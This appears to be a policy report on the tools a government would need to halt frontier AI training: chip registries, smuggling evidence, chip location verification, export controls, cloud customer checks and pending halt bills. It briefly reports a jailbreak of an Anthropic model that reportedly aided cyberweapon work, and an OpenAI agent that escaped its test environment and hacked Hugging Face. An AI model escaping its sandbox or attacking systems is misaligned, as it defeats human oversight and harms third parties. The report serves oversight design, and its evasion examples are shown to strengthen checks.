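Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Each company can list the chips it received from its factories and say who bought them. Officials can check those lists against the factories' output and against sales of the specialised memory that AI chips need, which only a handful of suppliers make. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold and distributed. A registry run by the US government won't get Huawei's records unless the Chinese government agrees.

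The company that buys AI chips is often not the one that uses them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Some is even rented from rivals. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Dealers would therefore have to report resales, and cloud companies would have to report the chips they hold and the customers who rent large blocks of them.

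Officials then compare the list with evidence that owners don't control, such as electricity use. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips because of cooling and other equipment. A site with 60,000 registered H100s should therefore draw at most about

60,000 × 700 watts × 2 = 84 megawatts.

If the utility is supplying 140 megawatts, the owner has to explain why the site is using enough power for another 40,000 chips. A low reading is less informative because the chips may be idle. Satellite images help find large undeclared sites, since new substations and cooling plants are hard to hide, but the images won't reveal a few racks in an ordinary office building.

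Officials can also use trade statistics to decide where to look for smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI says this gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap isn't proof of smuggling, because customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently.

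Inspectors can't examine every chip, but a random sample goes a long way. If 1% of registered chips are missing from their stated locations, a sample of 300 has a

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of including at least one of them. Detecting a loss of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000.

But checking labels isn't enough, because smugglers can fake them. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites a 2024 investigation by The Information into smugglers who had advance notice of an inspection. They copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines. Inspectors should arrive unannounced and verify each chip's identity using a cryptographic key built into the hardware. Even then, inspecting a sample of registered chips can't reveal chips that were never registered.

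The last step, tracking chips as they are resold or scrapped, must continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips probably last three to six years, so owners will soon retire them in very large numbers. An owner could report a chip as scrapped and keep using it, so an inspector or approved recycler should witness the destruction. In a resale, the seller should stay responsible for the chip until the buyer confirms delivery.

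An entry needs at least the following:

| Information | Why officials need it |
|---|---|
| Serial number and built-in key | To tell the chip from another with a copied label |
| Maker, model and date of manufacture | To convert a number of chips into compute |
| Address, and position in the building | To find one chip among 100,000 |
| Site operator, with an emergency contact | To reach somebody who can turn it off |
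| Current and past owners | To see where a missing chip left the records |
| Any customer renting a large block for months | To know who may be training a model |
| Status: in transit, stored, installed, broken or destroyed | To stop chips from vanishing between sale and installation |
| Date and method of the last check | To separate an owner's word from an inspector's observation |

Barnett expects that some governments won't want to list the chips in sensitive military data centres. Officials with security clearance could keep a classified list of them. That may be enough for a domestic halt, but a rival state would have no reason to trust the list.

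### What a 99% complete registry would miss

Epoch AI's total of about 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 covers only the five big designers and doesn't account for retired chips. Most of the estimates behind it could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The table shows how much of that total an incomplete registry would miss.

| Share of compute registered | H100-equivalents missed | Clusters of 100,000 | Clusters of 10,000 |
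|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 200,000 | 2 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 0 | 2 |

A cluster of 100,000 chips is small by 2026 standards, but it could still train a powerful model. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, so 200,000 could support several.

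The number of chips a registry misses also grows with the stock. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total has grown at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, and a registry that is still 99% complete will miss 500,000.

A percentage also doesn't show where the missing chips are. If clerical errors left 200,000 chips unrecorded across thousands of sites, it would hardly matter for a halt, but a single owner hiding that many could carry on training. Officials should worry less about average accuracy than about the largest cluster they could have missed.

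### The evidence on smuggling

Most known smuggling of AI chips is to China. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips there since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock, so a registry that relied only on sellers' paperwork would start with at least that share recorded in the wrong place.

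Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate chip smuggling. The first added up publicly alleged diversions and scaled up the total, assuming that journalists and investigators had detected about a quarter of the real amount. The second multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by their likely sales. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, but the detection rate comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the sales per vendor come from an earlier think-tank model. The estimate is good enough to show that smuggling is large, but not precise enough for officials to know how many chips to look for.

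There is also direct evidence of a market. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese websites. The advertised stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, though CNAS warned that these data were "patchy and likely unreliable".

Courts have tested little of the evidence of chip smuggling. The alleged cases in Epoch AI's database total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, but the one plea deal it cites covers 1,776 chips. In the largest case, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China.

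Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the most useful case for anyone designing a registry. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

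The official record on Megaspeed is more limited than the headlines suggest. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into the company in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has announced no charges, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. Nvidia says it blocked sales to Megaspeed voluntarily in June 2025, without a formal warning from the government. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records a month earlier. US officials also suspect a former Megaspeed executive, with whom Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang had a relationship, of spying for China. That allegation prompted much of the attention in Congress, but it doesn't show where the chips went.

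Huang gave a closed interview to two House committees on 1 December 2026. In a prepared statement, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. The Republican summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), gives a weaker account, in which Huang had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. Neither version implicates Megaspeed, but in both Huang retreated from his 2025 claim that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

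Two days later, Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Its chairman, Tim Scott, cited "troubling reports" of diversion to Chinese-owned companies. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Their opening statements are accusations and give no new count of missing chips.

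The most telling detail for a registry is that Huang told the House committees he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. Nvidia has sales records and had made an inventory of Megaspeed's sites, but no public authority had the job of comparing the two.

### How a chip can show where it is

Investigators could have narrowed down the Megaspeed question quickly if each chip could have provided evidence of its location. Brass and Aarne proposed a way to do this in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). Their method uses the time a signal takes to travel instead of GPS, because an owner can fake GPS signals.

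A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

300 × *t* ÷ 2 = 150*t* kilometres.

A server in Singapore is about 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. If a chip replies to that server within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Replies to several servers narrow the area further, since the chip must be within the calculated distance of each one.

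The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables seldom run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Officials shouldn't tighten the limit to allow for these delays, because a smuggler might find a faster route than they assumed. The loose limit is therefore a problem near borders. If the server and the data centre are both 100 kilometres from a border, only a reply within about 0.7 milliseconds would prove that the chip hadn't crossed it, and signing alone may take longer.

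A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't speed it up. Relaying the signal through another country doesn't help, because that adds time. But if someone stole the chip's key, a small device in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen, so the method is only as secure as the hardware that protects the key.

A slow or missing reply gives inspectors a reason to visit but proves little, because the network may be congested or the chip switched off. A good reply doesn't show who is using the chip. Scott raised reports of Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet, and those chips would pass a location check. The checks don't cover chips that can't sign messages or were never registered.

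In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports them, says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software doesn't settle whether tracking is feasible, because it relies on customers to cooperate.

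### The Chip Security Act

Foster cosponsors the Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill that would require exported chips to carry some safeguard against diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

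That phrase gives the department wide discretion. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and the options include location signals, company attestations and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic visits give owners time to move incriminating equipment, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The copied serial numbers support that objection. A year is also a long deadline, although the department could act sooner.

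The bill's bigger limitation for a halt is that it covers only exports. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. If those shares hold, the mechanism would apply to at most about a quarter of future chips. American officials would need a separate rule for chips in the United States, the ones they could most easily order turned off.

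The bill is not yet law. In November 2026, Congress was considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill. Rehman expected the defence bill's final text in December. On 4 December, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), two Republican chairmen were still urging Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year.

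In July, Congress moved to add three export-control measures to the defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A tracking system that exists to keep chips out of China will be hard to turn into one that China trusts. That is a good reason to give a registry a legal basis separate from export controls.

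### Tests for a finished registry

A registry is good enough for a halt when the unaccounted-for chips are too few, or too scattered, to train a frontier model. If 10,000 H100-equivalents are enough to train one, a registry covering 20 million has to be 99.95% complete. No government will reach that level for chips sold before the registry began, since the smuggled stock alone may be 66 times larger than the 10,000 needed. Officials can still require near-perfect records for new chips while they search for large groups of old ones.

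Five checks would give a fair idea of whether they had succeeded.

1. The numbers balance. For each maker and quarter, the chips produced should equal those installed, stored, in transit and destroyed. Any remainder should be smaller than one training cluster.
2. Surprise inspections find what the registry lists. If 3,000 randomly chosen chips are all present and can prove their identity, officials can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% are missing.
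3. An independent search finds few new sites. Suppose a team that hasn't seen the registry identifies 200 AI data centres from power, planning and satellite records, and the registry lists 190 of them. Its coverage of such sites is then about 95%. The true figure is probably lower, because a well-hidden site can escape both lists.
4. Officials notice planted errors. A test team could move some government-owned chips without reporting it, copy a few serial numbers and try to fake a location reply. The registry's staff should detect most of this within days.
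5. The list works in a hurry. Within an hour of a mock order, officials should be able to name every site with more than 1,000 chips and reach someone at each who can turn them off. Officials may have only about a day to catch a forbidden training run, so a registry that takes a week to search would be too slow.

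## Using export controls and cloud customer checks for a halt

Officials could use a chip registry to find chips, but it wouldn't give them the legal power to stop anyone from using those chips. A government that wanted a halt before its legislature granted that power would have to rely on rules written for other purposes. In the United States, the most useful are export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Congress and the Commerce Department have also considered making cloud companies check who rents their chips and why.

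American officials can use export controls to cut off new chips and, as they showed in June 2026, to get a commercial model taken offline within hours. But these controls give them no clear way to stop an American company from training a model in its own data centre.

### How US export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled items that includes advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. A company that wants to export one of these items checks whether it needs a licence for the destination. If it does, the company tells BIS who the buyer is and how the buyer will use the item. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions.

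Some rules depend on the buyer instead of the product. BIS publishes an Entity List of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, often even with ordinary goods. Exporters also need a licence if they know the buyer will use an item for certain purposes, such as building weapons of mass destruction.

American controls also cover many goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for an item made abroad if its manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC uses American tools in its Taiwanese factories, so the US can restrict where TSMC sends advanced chips, even those designed by non-American companies.

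An export can also happen within one country. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, the law can treat this as an export to the employee's home country, called a "deemed export".

BIS can also act without writing a general rule, by sending one company an "is informed" letter that immediately requires a licence for a particular kind of transaction (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The Commerce Department has used these private letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, often before announcing broader restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

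| Existing tool | Possible use in a halt | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for chips and chip-making machines | Stop the growth of compute abroad | Chips already delivered keep running |
| Conditions on those licences | Make foreign data centres report large training runs and suspend them on request | Only buyers who need a licence have to accept |
| Entity List and other end-user rules | Cut off supplies to a foreign developer that defies a halt | The developer keeps the chips it has |
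| Foreign direct product rule | Apply the same restrictions to chips made abroad | It can't stop a supply chain that China controls |
| Letter to a named company | Impose a licence requirement the same day | It covers only exports, however broadly officials define them |

Licence conditions look the most promising. A buyer who wants 50,000 chips has a good reason to accept inspections and agree to suspend training on request, and officials have the most leverage before delivery. But on Epoch AI's figures, only about 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone outside the United States and China. Licence conditions would cover even less, because some allied countries can buy these chips without a licence.

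### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of these letters against an AI model for the first time. Anthropic had just released its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before it could export or transfer either model. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

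That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline worldwide by midnight, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The two sides disagree about why this happened. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. In Sacks's account, which Rozenshtein summarises, the jailbreak could help someone make a working cyberweapon, and Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official gave a somewhat different reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened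 its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It said that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic still supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

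Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let approved organisations use Mythos 5, after Anthropic promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, as it announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

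Export controls can work without a physical chokepoint. Anthropic was able to take the models down in under seven hours because they ran on servers it controlled. R Street's argument that export controls only work where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of goods with serial numbers, is therefore too strong. But if Anthropic had published the weights, the letter would have come too late, which is why Khawam (2026) also emphasises choosing the right chokepoint in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

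The case is good evidence that a government can quickly get one cooperative company to shut down a service. It is much weaker evidence about a halt, since the order left Anthropic free to train a successor and didn't apply to its competitors.

### The legal basis for the order

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal provisions that Lutnick cited. One lets BIS require licences for exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but Lutnick's order covered foreigners of every nationality and didn't specify which intelligence uses he had in mind. The other, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

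Even if both provisions apply, the government still has to show that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user receives answers but never sees the weights or the source code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it said that merely potential access to technology isn't a "release" of it. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. This reply isn't very convincing, because people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from its machine-readable form with enough work, and the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that form.

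Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which the export is the model's answer. Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology even if access to the model doesn't. This theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers to justify a ban on all foreign use.

The government would have a stronger case for controlling the weights, which both analyses treat as technology. The Biden administration had added some model weights to the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Restoring such a control would prevent foreign employees from handling the weights without a licence, which could badly disrupt a training project that depends on those employees. Rozenshtein warns that it might also exclude researchers the company needs to fix the safety problem. A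 team of US citizens and permanent residents could carry on training, and customers who only use a model online would be unaffected.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it. Members of Congress had also questioned the order, which Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) describes as a significant new use of these powers. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and weren't legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping that review helps in an emergency, but a government planning a halt that might last years shouldn't rely on such a contested definition of "export".

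### A licensing system without a licensing law

Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly avoided creating a licensing requirement. Just Security argues that Trump couldn't lawfully have created one by executive order without authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress.

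Companies soon had reason to seek approval anyway. Shortly after the Anthropic letter, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In October, Conner (2026) argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that these actions amount to de facto licensing. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration had reportedly finalised its framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner points out that the public therefore doesn't know which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether companies may share their models with other governments.

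"De facto licensing" is a fair description, although the arrangement depends on companies believing that a refusal will bring another letter. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based," according to PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, including the failure to hire experts.

The main benefit of this system for a halt is that officials examine each model before release, so they will know early roughly what the leading companies can build. But the system controls only releases, so a company that can't release a model can still use it internally, including to develop the next one. Officials would need to see training plans months earlier to stop a dangerous model from being built.

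### Customer checks for cloud companies

Cloud companies could provide some of that information. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, common in banking, require a business to identify its customers and sometimes to report what they do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed KYC rules that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. The department could also have restricted accounts held by particular foreigners or in particular countries.

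President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a provisional threshold for those reports of 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that minimum speed could reach the threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1 million seconds,

or a little under 12 days. The proposed deadline for a report was 15 days after the transaction, or after the provider learned of it. A customer could therefore have finished training before the government heard about it.

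The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back, which removed the instruction to collect training reports. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump had signed in 2021.

Congress has since concentrated on keeping foreign customers away from American chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology over the internet. If it became law, the Commerce Department could require a licence before a Chinese company rented restricted chips in a place like Singapore. Cloud companies would then have to know who their foreign customers were, but the bill wouldn't require reports on American ones.

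Similar language may pass sooner as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three chip bills to it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes it as the first sign of his support. Congress has not yet passed the package.

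- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. Partner countries would have 150 days to align their own controls.

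These bills would make it easier to limit compute in China and to find exported chips. As Faisal describes them, none would let officials stop a training run in the United States.

### How a cloud provider could report and suspend a training run

Suppose a new company wants to rent 50,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The cloud provider would first establish who owns the company and who is paying. It would then calculate the most computation the customer could do:

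50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

The booking is above the 2023 threshold, so the provider would ask what the chips are for and report the booking before giving the customer access. The report should list the customer's real owner, the site, the number of chips, the dates and a contact who can stop the work.

If a customer says it only wants to run a chatbot, the provider can partly check this without reading the customer's data. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips exchange data with one another at a steady rate for weeks. A chatbot's chips exchange more data with the outside world, and demand varies with the time of day. But some newer training methods have a model attempt tasks repeatedly, which looks more like ordinary use, and a determined customer could generate fake traffic. Because traffic patterns can mislead, an odd one should lead to questions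 or an inspection, not an automatic shutdown.

Customers could also split the work among providers. If a developer rents 20,000 chips for 30 days from each of three providers, each provider sees at most 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about half the threshold, but together they supply about 1.6 × 10²⁶. Only an agency that receives all three reports could spot this, and the providers would file them only if the reporting threshold were well below the level at which officials would order a halt.

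If an order came, the provider would confirm that it was genuine, stop the job and block the customer's access to those chips. It would keep the activity logs and the latest checkpoint, and would have to prevent the customer from downloading that checkpoint and resuming training elsewhere. Providers already have the technical means to suspend an account, for example when a customer doesn't pay. But they would need protection from lawsuits by customers whose work they stopped, which is one reason to create a clear legal power to order a halt.

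### What these rules don't cover

Export law applies to transfers, so it doesn't reach an American company that trains a model at home and keeps foreigners away from the weights. Only a domestic law would properly fill this gap. The government does have some informal leverage, since the same company probably wants licences for data centres abroad, and Anthropic obeyed the June order despite doubts about its legality. But Anthropic was giving up revenue from two models for what an official had suggested might be a few weeks. A company told to stop its main research indefinitely would have far more reason to go to court.

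Cloud checks don't cover companies that own their chips. They would cover much of the work of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their hardware, but not that of Google, which trains its models on its own chips. Requiring whoever operates a large cluster to report their own training runs as well as their customers' would fix this. Biden's 2023 order included a separate reporting duty for developers and owners of large clusters, but that duty also ended when Trump revoked the order.

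Foreign cloud companies may ignore American reporting rules, but most of those outside China depend on American-designed chips, so the US can make customer checks a condition of supply. Nvidia has already made its tracking software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. Allied governments could also adopt matching rules, which would work better than relying on Washington to police companies in their countries. Neither approach would reach a Chinese provider using Huawei chips.

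China's likely reaction is the hardest of these problems, because more export controls won't fix it. After years of American efforts to restrict its access to chips, China could reasonably suspect that a proposed halt was another way to keep it behind. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would leave the US with less leverage later. Defenders of the controls can answer that they limit how much Chinese compute inspectors would have to check, and that Washington could offer to relax them in return for a halt.

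That offer is worth developing, but sending China more chips without restrictions would make it easier for China to break the agreement. It would be safer to supply chips only to monitored data centres that run existing models. The pending defence bill would make even this harder to promise. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the best chips for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. A president negotiating a halt would therefore need Congress's support before offering China either kind.

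## The legal power to order a halt

A lasting halt needs a domestic law, but as of early December 2026, no US statute expressly lets an official order a developer to stop training. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would, but most deal with one dangerous model at a time. The European Union can already make a company withdraw a model from the EU market, and China can suspend AI services, but their rules mainly cover products rather than training.

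### What the law has to settle

A usable law must specify who can order a halt. A cabinet secretary can act within hours, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did against Anthropic in June, but may act on weak evidence. A judge would be a better check, but the government would have to prepare a case before anything stopped. Either way, the law should name a deputy in case that person is unavailable, because a large cluster could finish a forbidden training run in about a day.

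The finding that officials must make before ordering a halt is harder to draft. Congress could require evidence that a particular model is about to cause harm. That protects companies well, but the order may come too late if the aim is to prevent anyone from building such a model. Congress could instead require officials to show only that a company is training above a compute limit. That is easy to prove, but the order would also stop harmless models.

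The law must also list the activities it covers. If it bans only release, a company can still use its models internally, and if it also bans internal use, the company can still train new ones. A halt therefore has to cover training, including later stages such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

Short time limits and early court review reduce the risk of abuse. But a halt may have to last for years, and if a court must approve the order before it takes effect, the training run might finish first. Penalties have to be large compared with what a company gains by ignoring the order. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $90 million over three months, about the price of 3,000 H100s. A frontier developer could treat that as a business expense, so the threat of prison for executives probably matters more.

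### Emergency powers already in force

A president can declare a national emergency, but the declaration only activates powers that Congress has written into other laws. Several existing laws could affect AI companies, though none is well suited to ordering a halt.

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions that involve foreign interests, if a serious threat comes largely from abroad. It could cut a developer off from foreign investors, but it is a poor basis for stopping an American company from using its own chips.
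- The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers and direct materials and facilities to national defence. In theory the government could book the computing time that a training run needs. It would have to pay for that time, and Congress wrote the law to get things made. President Biden's 2023 reporting rules for AI developers relied on the same act's information-gathering powers.
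- Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close or take over wire communications during a war or threat of war. This might disconnect a data centre from the internet, but a training run inside one building could continue.
- Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order temporary changes to the generation and delivery of electricity in an emergency. Its purpose is to keep power flowing, so using it to disconnect a customer would invite a lawsuit.

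The Supreme Court has also limited how far presidents can stretch such laws. In 1952 it ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. Stopping frontier AI development would surely be such a decision, so a company would have a strong case against a long halt.

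The Trump administration has relied on cooperation instead. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which is in force, set up voluntary reviews of new models but doesn't give officials the power to block anything. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), which several senators sent to the administration, argues that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework".

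In October the White House also unveiled a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Those auditors could one day supply the evidence for a halt order. But a White House task force can't create penalties that Congress hasn't authorised, so officials would need a separate law to punish a company that missed the deadline.

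### The bills before Congress

None of the texts in this table is law. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, and Anthropic's text is a proposal to lawmakers.

| Text | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | What they could stop | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | A dangerous AI system, by slowing it or shutting it down | Fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
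| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce Secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Development, internal use and release | Orders of 45 and then 90 days, renewable; fines of up to $10 million a day; prison |
| FRONTIER Act, December 2026 revision | The government, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department | The model is dangerous | Dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards; stronger state laws survive |
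| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 draft | Commerce Secretary | Serious and immediate danger, or unacceptable danger before release | Release, and dangerous models in an emergency | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The model lacks approval | Release | Independent organisations test the models |
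| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Release or use | Overrides some state AI laws |

The AI Kill Switch Act would leave many details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, including which companies, models and incidents the law would cover, Roll Call reported. The bill would apply to models that cost at least $100 million to train and exempt incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026). That exemption needs careful wording, because a broad one could exclude emergencies that begin during testing, as one did days before the bill appeared. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment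 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of its hacking ability.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It would require companies to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise the administration's current approach. Like that approach, the licence requirement would apply too late to stop a developer from training a dangerous model.

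The SAFE AI Act comes closer to regulating development across the industry. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before staff or customers use them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could require companies to set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities, or on the resources used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Very low limits for every company would resemble a halt, but a court might not accept a limit of zero under a law written to pace development.

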